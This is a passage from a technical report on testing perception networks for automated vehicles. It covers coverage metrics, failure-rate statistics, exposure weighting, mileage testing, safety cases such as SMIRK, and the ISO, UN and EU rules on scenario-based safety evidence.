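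The experiment may understate a real relation. Chen and colleagues note that unaltered images caused few errors in many of the networks, so the share of errors hardly differed between sets, which made any correlation with coverage hard to detect. But *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, cites a 2019 study in which Li, Ma, Xu and Cao also found no significant correlation on unaltered inputs. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests mainly to the adversarial methods used to generate them.

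Defenders of neuron coverage reply that finer measures do better. Usman and colleagues gradually replaced up to 10% of a test set with adversarial images, and 10 of 14 coverage measures rose. When they instead used images with a hidden marker that the network had learned to misclassify, only five rose. The published comparison rescales each measure to its own range, so a tiny increase looks as large as a big one.

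Surprise coverage has more support. It measures how much the activations for each test input differ from those seen in training, divides the range of differences into sections and counts the sections filled. In tests by Chen and colleagues, its correlation with errors on altered driving images ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. It showed no such correlation on unaltered images, so it may mainly detect the alterations. Its results also depended on the range chosen. Lowering the upper limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of the inputs reduced its correlation with the share of adversarial images in one MNIST test from 0.91 to 0.08.

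Another reply is that coverage measures variety rather than errors. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which neuron coverage rose with the number of different classes in the test set. That could be useful, but a tester with a list of driving conditions can measure variety more directly. The tester can also use the list to decide what to photograph next, whereas a camera crew can't plan an image to raise the activation of a particular neuron.

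Cody and colleagues present their MNIST results as a refutation of the 2019 critics, who tested coverage of neurons. Set-difference coverage concerns properties of the images, so results for one measure are weak evidence about the other. The MNIST results therefore do little to refute the critics, and the poor record of neuron coverage isn't evidence against scenario coverage.

### An experiment that would settle the question

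To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need a large pool of real driving images with category labels and ground truth. They could run several detectors on the whole pool first, as Wan and Wang did with their 400 combinations, and then calculate what any smaller test set would have found. Each set would contain the same number of images, say 300, chosen in one of these ways:

- to cover as many pairs of conditions as possible
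- at random from the pool, which reflects how often conditions occur in the recordings
- by drawing a scenario at random and then an image of it, so that rare scenarios are as likely as common ones
- by a search that uses the results so far to choose the next image

The two kinds of random selection separate the benefit of including rare conditions from the benefit of covering every pair. A covering set contains more rare conditions than ordinary recordings do. If randomly drawn scenarios reveal as many failures as a covering set, the benefit comes from including rare conditions, and covering every pair adds nothing. Researchers would have to draw many sets with each method, because one covering set can do much better than another. Every image the search tries has to count towards the 300.

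The score should be the number of distinct failures. If a detector misses the same truck in 50 consecutive frames, that is one failure. It is harder to decide whether the detector missed two different trucks for the same reason, and reviewers will sometimes disagree, as they did about duplicates in the check of WM-Cov. Reviewers should at least group the failures without knowing which method found them.

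Search would probably find the most failures, since it is designed to do so. Coverage could still be worthwhile if it found failures the other methods missed, so the researchers should also count the failures that only one method revealed. They could repeat the comparison with 30 scenarios and ten images of each to see whether errors depend more on the combination of conditions or on the individual image.

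Even a large pool will contain few or no images of the rarest combinations of conditions, where coverage should have its greatest advantage over random selection. Synthetic images could supply the missing combinations, but some of the failures would then be caused by flaws in the generated images. The researchers would have to stage at least some of these scenes and record them with real cameras, or the experiment would leave out the conditions for which testers most need a systematic method.

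## What a covered scenario says about the failure rate

A network's failure rate in a scenario is the share of all the scenario's images that the network gets wrong. A single passed test is weak evidence about that rate.

Suppose testers draw n images of a scenario independently and at random, and the network's failure rate there is θ. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

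1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A network with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

| Images without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With about 30 or more images, the bound is close to 3/n, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many images. One failure among 300 images raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

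PICT's 21 tests for the Bosch intersection each cover a different scenario, so even if a network passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate in each of those scenarios is 95%, at 95% confidence. Testing all 9,216 feasible scenarios with 300 images each would take almost 2.8 million images. Even then, the tests would miss some weak spots, because a network that fails on 1% of a scenario's images has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The images must also be independent, which rules out 300 frames of the same pedestrian.

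### Exposure and the overall rate

The failure rate over all driving depends on how often each scenario occurs, which is its exposure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write it as a sum over all scenarios:

overall failure rate = Σ (exposure × failure rate in the scenario)

The exposures add up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a vehicle encounters only three scenarios.

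| Scenario | Exposure | Failure rate | Failures per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |
| Rainy night | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Foggy night | 0.1% | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| All | 100% | | 68.9 |

Foggy nights account for one image in a thousand but 73% of the failures. Halving the failure rate on foggy nights would prevent 25 failures per million images, more than occur in the other two scenarios combined.

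A tester with no foggy images cannot rule out that the network always fails in fog, which would mean 1,000 failures per million images. If an improved network passed 300 random foggy images, this upper limit would fall to about 10 per million. Establishing the same limit for clear days takes about 270,000 random clear-day images without a failure, although a single image is enough to cover that cell. This is why Zhao and colleagues say that the remaining risk is still unknown when a test set reaches 100% coverage.

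### Importance and frequency

The weights in the coverage formula represent importance rather than frequency, but they are easy to confuse with exposures because both assign a number to each driving condition. Suppose a tester gives clear days a weight of 1, rainy nights 5 and foggy nights 10, and uses these weights to average the failure rates in the table. Foggy nights then count as 10/16 of all driving instead of 1/1,000, and the resulting failure rate is 3.1%, about 450 times the true rate.

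The opposite mistake is to collect images in proportion to each scenario's exposure. Of 1,000 images, 900 would then show clear days, 99 rainy nights and one a foggy night. The network fails on 5% of foggy images, so it would have a 95% chance of passing on the only image that could reveal its main weakness.

Wiesbrock gives a simpler example, a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on randomly photographed cats and dogs there would be 90.7%. Both testers can get this figure from their existing results by calculating accuracy separately for each animal and weighting the two by the real proportions.

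Wiesbrock extends his objection to combinatorial tests to Cheng and colleagues' weighted categories, but they never claimed that their weights were frequencies.

Missing a pedestrian is worse than missing a traffic cone, so an estimate of harm has to multiply exposure and failure rate by severity, the expected damage from a failure. If a team combines frequency and severity in one importance weight, nobody can separate them later to calculate a failure rate.

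### Quota sampling

Filling categories with images resembles quota sampling in polls, where an interviewer has to find, say, 50 women over 60 but can choose which ones, and may pick those who look willing to talk. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that people build image datasets the same way. They define the classes, sometimes set a number for each, then take whatever images they can find or photograph. The results may not hold for other images of the same classes. In one of their examples, the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that a non-random sample of Italian towns gave poor results for characteristics its makers had not controlled. A driving dataset could similarly have the right mix of weather and light but too few pedestrians in dark coats.

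Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula for the error of an accuracy estimate. Let N be the number of images the network could ever encounter and n the number in the test set. The correlation between being selected for the test set and being correctly classified is ρ, and σ² is the variance of the results, which are 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one. The mean squared error is then

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

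where E[ρ²] is the average of the squared correlation. If the test set contains half of all possible images, the two middle factors multiply to almost exactly 1. With E[ρ²] = 0.01, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, the error is σ²/100. A random sample of n images from a large population has an error of σ²/n, so half the population is worth only 100 random images. The variance is at most 1/4, so the typical error can be as large as 5 percentage points. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, the test set in this example would have 5 × 10¹⁹.

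By Goldman and Tsotsos's own limit, E[ρ²] cannot exceed about n/N when the sample is a tiny part of the population. For a million images out of 10²⁰, that is 10⁻¹⁴. No test set that people could collect would reach 0.01, so a result calculated for 0.01 doesn't mean that testers need half of all possible images.

Their more general point holds, though. Even with the smaller correlation, the formula allows an error of up to σ², the same as from a single random image, however large the test set is. Suppose a network fails on 1% of all images, and collectors are half as likely to pick an image it gets wrong as one it gets right. The measured failure rate will be about 0.5%, whether they collect ten thousand images or ten million. They can't detect this bias from the test set alone, because calculating ρ requires knowing the true accuracy or how the images were selected. Goldman and Tsotsos cite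 a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was only as accurate as a random sample of ten.

### When stratified estimates work

Survey statisticians also divide populations into groups, but they draw people at random within each group, a method called stratified sampling. Testers can do the same with scenarios by measuring the failure rate on a sample from each one, multiplying it by the scenario's exposure (its share of driving) and adding up the results. If the exposures are right and the sampling within each scenario is random, this gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, even when the test set has far more fog than the road does.

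Goldman and Tsotsos accept this in principle. Their conditions for a reliable quota sample include group sizes from a trustworthy external source and nearly random selection within each group. They therefore object to how people choose images, and using categories can improve the estimate. In the three-scenario example, a random sample of 10,000 images has a 50% chance of containing no failures. With 1,000 random foggy-night images, the tester would see about 50 failures and could estimate that foggy nights contribute 50 failures per million images, give or take about 7.

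If the images within a scenario aren't selected at random, the estimate can still be right as long as the network fails equally often on all images of the scenario. Wiesbrock wants testers to refine their categories until this is likely. He admits that hardly anyone can do so systematically with realistic resources. This is hard because testers often don't discover which condition matters until after a failure, as with the white truck in snow.

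### Whether driving data meet the conditions

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines exposure as the expected number of encounters with a type of situation per hour of driving and estimates it by counting encounters in recordings. Multiplying exposure by the failure rate per encounter gives failures per hour. The recordings must come from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, because a count from dry Arizona would underestimate how often a vehicle in Seattle encounters rain.

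Counts of rare conditions are also very uncertain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues therefore calculate a range for each exposure in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), combining the counts with a range of prior opinions. Suppose 1,000 independent observations include one foggy night. Experts had expected foggy nights to make up between 0.05% and 0.5% of observations, and the team gives their opinion as much weight as another 1,000 observations. This adds between 0.5 and 5 imaginary foggy nights to the real one. Dividing by 2,000 gives an exposure between 0.075% and 0.3%. With the failure rates in the table, the overall rate is between about 56 and 169 failures per million images.

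The group uses these exposures to measure how representative a test set is. One of its measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each scenario's share of the tests and its exposure. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. With the exposures in the table, a test set of 90% clear days, 10% rainy nights and no fog has a distance of only 0.001, although it omits the scenario that causes most of the failures. A set with equal numbers of all three has a distance of 0.57 but would be much more useful for finding out how the network performs in fog. Testers who weight their results by exposure therefore don't need a representative mix of scenarios, though the images within each scenario must still be representative.

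If a fleet records all its drives, testers can draw separate encounters at random from each cell. Goldman and Tsotsos describe a medical equivalent, in which every X-ray a hospital takes in a year serves as a random sample for that hospital. Applying the result to other hospitals or later years requires further assumptions. Applying a fleet's result to other cities does too, and Zhao and colleagues add that new roads and roadworks change exposures over time.

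The data can come close to meeting both requirements for common conditions in an area where a fleet already drives, but usually not for rare conditions. All the foggy-night recordings may come from two nights on the same few roads, so even thousands of images may cover only two instances of fog. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes driving conditions as long-tailed, meaning that many different cases each occur so rarely that they may be missing from the data, yet developers have to account for the risk they add. The paper also notes that rare cases aren't necessarily difficult.

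Staged and generated images can fill coverage gaps, but they are not a random sample of real traffic. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether simulated and real tests give similar failure rates. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these samples give only 83%, so the simulator fails the check. When failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. A simulator that also produces none may then pass, even though it misses failures that a larger real sample could reveal.

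### Estimating what nobody has seen

The sum over scenarios leaves out any scenario that isn't on the list. But ISO 21448, as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), also requires testing to show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Testers can't measure failure rates in scenarios they have never seen, but they can estimate how often such scenarios will occur.

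The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, does this with a single division:

share of future observations that belong to unseen types ≈ types seen exactly once / number of observations

If 10,000 encounters include 40 types that occurred once each, about 0.4% of future encounters will belong to types not yet seen. This estimate comes from removing one encounter at random and treating it as the next one. Its type is new to the remaining data only if that type occurred once, and the chance of picking such an encounter is 40 in 10,000.

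The estimate needs independent observations and can be far off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. For 10,000 observations, that means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the 0.4% in the example. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true share for every distribution. Good–Turing does well when there are many rare types, as in a power law, and fails when frequencies fall as fast as in a geometric distribution. Driving conditions have a long tail, which is favourable but doesn't establish that the estimate is accurate for a particular dataset.

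Software testers already use the method. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through a program as a newly discovered species and estimates the chance that the next random input will reveal another. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to machine learning by also counting conditions that occur in the data but too rarely to support a reliable result. It applies the idea to sensing devices rather than cars.

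The highD recordings show how the Good–Turing estimate can mislead when applied to driving. In the analysis by de Gelder and colleagues, each of the ten types of situation occurred at least ten times. Because none occurred exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though a quarter of the recorded time matched none of the ten types. The program searched only for situations on its list, so it could not have reported a new one. The method requires a classification that assigns every stretch of driving to a type, even one that nobody has named.

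Repeated observations also make the estimate too low. If five recording cars pass the same overturned lorry, that single event appears in the data five times and no longer counts as seen once. Testers should therefore count separate events rather than images or cars.

The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to get every kind of coupon. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) used it in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* to judge whether real driving data contained all types of scenario. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) adds an imaginary undiscovered category with a chosen frequency and calculates how many recorded scenarios are needed to include it and all the known ones with a given confidence.

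If a category accounts for one scenario in 10,000, about 30,000 independent scenarios are enough to be 95% confident of seeing it at least once. For 100 categories that are each this rare, it takes about 76,000 to be 95% confident of seeing them all. These numbers depend on the frequency the tester chooses. A category that accounts for one scenario in a million has only a 7% chance of appearing among those 76,000.

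### Test mileage

Testers can avoid listing scenarios altogether by letting the vehicle drive and counting failures per mile. The vehicle then encounters every condition as often as it occurs, including those nobody thought of. But serious failures are rare per mile, so the distances are enormous. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the rule from ISO 21448 for a test drive without a hazardous event:

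distance = −ln(α) / acceptable rate

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so this is the 3/n rule from the start of this section with miles in place of images. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph about twelve and a half years.

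Waymo reports having driven almost that far, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

The published comparisons do not show whether the condition of no deaths is met. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over the first 220 million miles. Some of these crashes still occurred, and the figure does not separate deaths from serious injuries.

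Less severe crashes are common enough for a much firmer comparison. Waymo calculates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes across 270 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, although its size depends on Waymo's estimate of how human drivers would have done on the same roads.

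Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas, and Quartz notes that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, whereas the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation covers all US roads, including rural ones. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo changed its software many times. After the school bus failures that followed the August 2025 release, for example, the miles driven with earlier versions were little evidence about the new one. The ISO rule also requires test routes to cover the relevant hazardous scenarios, and a serious enough failure means changing the system and starting again. Mileage testing therefore still requires checking which conditions the miles included.

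Mileage and scenario tests also find different faults. Zhao and colleagues compare them for a vehicle whose failures all occur in one scenario, assuming developers fix the fault as soon as a test reveals it. Suppose there are 100 scenarios and 10,000 tests, either drawn at random from ordinary driving or divided equally among the scenarios.

| Exposure of the faulty scenario | Failure rate in it | Chance that random driving finds the fault | Chance that equal testing finds it |
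|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 99% | 39% |

Equal testing gives the scenario 1% of the tests, so it is better than random driving at finding the fault if the scenario makes up less than 1% of driving, and worse if it makes up more. However, the fault in the common scenario is more harmful, causing 500 failures per million encounters, ten times as many as the other. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of faults like these would make a product hardly any safer.

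## How coverage is used in a safety case

Before a manufacturer puts an automated vehicle on public roads, it has to combine coverage figures, failure rates and test mileage into one argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Engineers call this argument and its supporting evidence a safety case. It starts from a broad claim about a system in a particular use, such as "this emergency braking system is acceptably safe on rural roads by day". Engineers then break the claim down until they can support each part with a test result, a calculation or a document.

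An argument must connect a test result to a claim. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 990 of 1,000 images, and the claim is that it will find at least 98% of pedestrians on the road. The argument must include reasons to believe that these images are representative and that 98% is enough. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are facts that undermine the conclusion even if the evidence is genuine. For example, all 1,000 images might have come from the same afternoon.

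Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate boxes for claims, for the reasoning that breaks them into smaller claims, for evidence, and for context and assumptions. A team that puts its category list and constraints in the context or assumption boxes doesn't have to support them with evidence, so reviewers can easily miss a false constraint.

### Six claims about a pedestrian detector

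A team that wants to use coverage to argue that a pedestrian detector performs well enough in its ODD needs six supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The categories suffice | Comparison with published taxonomies, hazard analysis, accident reports, failures of earlier versions | A failure due to a condition missing from the list |
| The constraints are true | A reason for each rule, a review of all excluded cells, a search for violations in recordings | A real image of an excluded combination |
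| The feasible cells are filled | The coverage figure for a stated k, with a list of any empty cells | A feasible cell with too few images |
| Labels and images are valid | Checks by people, comparison of errors on real and synthetic images | A "foggy" cell whose images show no fog |
| Results within a class are alike | Several independent images per class, tests with small changes, searches for failures | Two images with the same labels, one with a detection and one with a miss |
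| Performance in each class is adequate | The miss rate in each class, with its upper bound, compared with a justified limit | A class above the limit, even if the average is below it |

The coverage figure is evidence only for the claim that the feasible cells are filled. Take a report for the Bosch intersection in which the images fill all 321 feasible pair cells. Each of the following problems would make one of the other claims false but leave the figure at 100%:

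- The detector misses people in dark coats. The list has no category for clothing, and everyone in the images wears bright colours.
- The team has wrongly excluded rain on an icy street, so it needs to fill only 320 cells.
- A labelling program has mistaken wet, reflecting streets for rain, and some "rainy" cells contain only dry weather.
- The detector finds one pedestrian and misses another in an image with the same labels.
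- The detector never finds a child at night.

Coverage would not change if the team replaced the detector with a program that always reports an empty road. The claim about filled cells also depends on two of the other claims, because the constraints determine which cells count and the labels determine which images fill them.

The safety case must also define "class". PICT's 21 tests cover all 321 pair cells but only 21 of the 9,216 feasible scenarios. If each scenario is a class, the team has no results for 9,195 classes. The team has at least one result for every class if each pair cell is a class, but its images of children at night may all show dry weather.

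The fewer images the team has of a class, the more its argument depends on the claim that results within the class are alike.

### The SMIRK emergency-braking system

Manufacturers rarely publish complete safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the pedestrian recognition in SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an autoencoder called the safety cage, rejects objects that look unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone.

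The ODD is deliberately simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The group followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a set of safety case patterns and a process for producing the evidence. Developers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the network must meet, and turn these into measurable requirements. They then specify and collect the data, train the network, test it on data not used in training, and test it again inside the complete system. Each of these six stages ends with its own argument. The method calls for 34 documents, datasets and other items, and SMIRK's safety case includes all of them.

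#### Data requirements

SMIRK has 20 data requirements under four headings:

- Relevant: for example, every image shows a road in the ODD from the car's viewpoint, with no more than one pedestrian.
- Complete: the images include every type of pedestrian in the ODD, speeds up to 15 km/h, all viewing angles, distances from 10 to 100 metres, and partial views.
- Balanced: the mix is fair with respect to gender and age, and some images contain no pedestrian.
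- Accurate: each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

The completeness requirements resemble a category list, but they specify the range of each condition and not combinations of conditions. The pedestrian types came from the simulator's catalogue, which had eight suitable figures. This list is complete within the simulator because no other types can appear there.

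Borg and colleagues compared the mix of pedestrians in the SMIRK data with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of the data, and people under 20 make up 12% of pedestrians killed. The percentages are close, but every child in the data is the same boy in the same clothes.

For each figure, the group simulated 616 runs. In 560 of them the figure crosses the road from the left or right, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56 it moves along the road towards or away from the car. The group ran every combination, 4,928 runs across all figures, so it did not need a covering set to generate its images.

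#### How the group divided the data

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | cylinder |
| Internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | sphere, cone |
| Verification | woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | cube, pyramid |

Developers trained the network on the development data and checked it on the internal test data. Engineers from another company, who had not helped develop the network, ran the final tests on the verification data.

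Each figure appears in only one dataset, so the verification data contain only three of the eight. A team trying to maximise the coverage of each dataset would have put all eight figures in every one, and the final test would have revealed much less about how the network handles a person it has not seen before.

The verification data consist of 208,884 images from only 1,888 runs, or about 110 images per run. Successive images show the same figure a tenth of a second apart, so they are far from independent.

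#### Results and the construction worker

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

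Borg and colleagues conclude that the network with its safety cage meets all the requirements. But the paper gives two limits for the share of sequences that may contain more than one miss. The written requirement allows 1%, and the results table allows 3%. SMIRK's share is 2.3%, so the conclusion holds for sequences only if the table's limit is the correct one.

SMIRK also performs worse on one type of pedestrian than its averages suggest. Adding the safety cage increased the number of images with a missed pedestrian by 2,762, all within 50 metres. The published breakdown by pedestrian type shows that 2,546 of these showed the construction worker. Each of the three pedestrian types appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of them. That is above the 7% limit, although the average for all three types is only 3.2%.

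The limit applies to the average, so SMIRK meets it as written. But the safety case also requires SMIRK to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, and the worker's result is a defeater for that requirement. The group examined the children as its most difficult class and didn't discuss the worker. The autoencoder may have rejected him because nobody in the development data wore similar clothes. If so, the problem would remain even with thousands of images in every cell.

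The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The group then checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. These show that SMIRK can reach 93%, but not that missing up to 7% of pedestrians is safe enough.

#### The claim of complete pairwise coverage

Borg and colleagues used equivalence classes to test the complete system. They chose six categories: the pedestrian's starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. The classes in these categories combine into 2,430 scenarios, from which a generator produced 25 tests. According to the paper, the tests cover every pair of classes from different categories.

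The list's six appearances and five directions form 30 pairs, and each test covers only one. The published tests cover 21, so they can't achieve full pair coverage unless constraints exclude the other nine. In all nine, a person moves straight towards the car or straight away from it.

The paper states no constraints. An unstated rule that somebody walking along the roadside is not on a collision course could explain some other gaps. It would not exclude these nine pairs, because any of the six people could walk down the middle of the road.

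Another 13 tests check that the car does not brake for other objects. None of them includes a stationary object on the road, although the list includes both "stationary" and "on the road". The tests therefore omit a traffic cone standing in the lane, which is probably the most ordinary case.

The planned values also differ from the recorded ones. In one test, the planned car speed was 15 to 20 m/s, but the recorded initial speed was 3.73 m/s. In about half of the 25 tests, the recorded speed lies outside the planned range, so coverage calculated from the plan does not measure the coverage of the tests the group ran.

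The group repeated all its tests with every numerical value randomly changed by up to 10%, and reports that these tests also passed. This is useful evidence that small changes within a class do not alter the result, at least in the simulator.

Borg and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simulator and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, partly because the simulated backgrounds lack variety. A simulated scene contains only what a script puts there, so the network sees few things that it might confuse with a person. They had to add cylinders to the training images before the network could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. A real road also has signposts, bins and deer, and they would need evidence that the network can tell those from pedestrians too.

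### What the standards require

Several standards for automated driving deal with scenarios or data, but they have different purposes.

| Standard | Subject | Relevance to coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a breakdown | Developers test known hazardous scenarios and assess the risk from unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Developers derive data requirements from safety requirements and check the data against them |
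| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based safety evaluation | Developers look systematically for critical scenarios |
| ISO 34503 | Taxonomy for ODDs | Supplies candidates for categories |
| ISO 34504 | Categorisation of scenarios | Supplies tags that developers can count |
| ISO 34505 | Evaluation of scenarios and generation of test cases | Helps turn selected scenarios into tests |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Developers must justify that their evidence is sufficient for the ODD |

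Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 sets a minimum coverage percentage for a perception network. ISO 21448 requires developers to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. UL 4600, an American standard, explicitly leaves out pass/fail criteria for safety.

De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish coverage from completeness. Coverage is how much of the ODD the scenarios span, and completeness is whether each scenario's description includes everything relevant. Relevance depends on the system. If a system responds differently to vehicles of different colours, the description must include colour. A team may not know in advance which details affect the system, as with the white truck in snow.

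Researchers have not agreed on a threshold either. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, a poster by Buermann, de Gelder and Op den Camp about their measures for recorded traffic, leaves suitable thresholds to future work.

Aviation sets a coverage threshold for its most critical software. The standard DO-178C requires tests to execute every statement and exercise every decision in the program, and developers have to explain or remove code that the tests don't reach. This works because the program determines the number of statements. In perception testing, the number of cells depends on a list of categories that the testers write, so 95% pair coverage of one list could be much easier to achieve than 80% of another. A regulator who wanted a comparable threshold would also have to specify the categories, constraints, value of k and number of images per cell.

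### United Nations and European Union rules

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is a company's procedures for finding and controlling risks.

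One of the two is a UN Regulation, for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. It cannot enter into force before late December 2026, because the underlying treaty gives countries six months to object. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. In January, the US representative said her government intended to publish the draft for public comment.

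The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that both drafts give more weight to the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than to strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that the draft prescribes no single performance metric. The published summaries mention no minimum coverage percentage.

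The practical effect will depend largely on a guidance document that was still a draft in the spring of 2026, with a revised version due in September. Some of the proposed changes relate to coverage testing. For example, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, suggested changing the paragraph on dependencies in the ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the new wording would clarify that dependencies exist between attribute values as well as between attributes. A rule that a one-lane road has no second lane is a dependency between values. The change would give manufacturers a natural place in the safety case to state their constraints.

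Another proposal concerns tests of the fall-back response, which is what the vehicle does when it can no longer continue normally. The European Commission's text encourages manufacturers to explain why they chose their scenarios and justify how many they used. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the revision removed references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. This gives manufacturers flexibility, but without a statistical standard, an assessor may find it hard to reject a test with too few scenarios.

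EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for fully automated vehicles. It includes traffic situations that manufacturers must consider where they are relevant to the ODD. Its one numerical target is an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the 3/n rule, showing that a vehicle meets the target from driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. The target applies to harm from the whole vehicle, and the regulation sets no coverage percentage for perception data.

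UN regulations become part of EU type approval either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025), so the UN Regulation does not automatically replace the EU rules.

### Whole-vehicle tests, audits and monitoring

Perception coverage is a small part of the evidence under the new UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests, a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitoring and reporting after deployment. Regulators call this a multi-pillar approach, in which each kind of evidence can reveal problems the others miss.

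SMIRK shows that image tests and vehicle tests can disagree. In all 25 tests with pedestrians, the network recognised the person at the first opportunity, yet the car hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one collision, a woman started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. Their closing speed was 19 m/s, which left about a second before impact, and the car was still travelling at 15.99 m/s when it hit her. Even half a second of hard braking should have reduced its speed by several metres per second. The paper does not explain why the speed hardly changed, but the test suggests a problem that no set of labelled images could reveal.

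A detection can count as an error for the network even when the vehicle responds to it correctly. In an image test, Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least half of their combined area. Many of the network's false detections were boxes around distant children that overlapped too little, though a car would be right to brake for those children.

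Track tests with real cameras and brakes can check whether the simulator simulates such cases correctly, but only for a limited number of scenarios. Tests on public roads add unscripted conditions.

Auditors examine the reasoning and the organisation. In the SMIRK project, reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, which led the group to add requirements to recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance. A coverage calculation could not have found that omission, because it is based on the existing requirements and categories.

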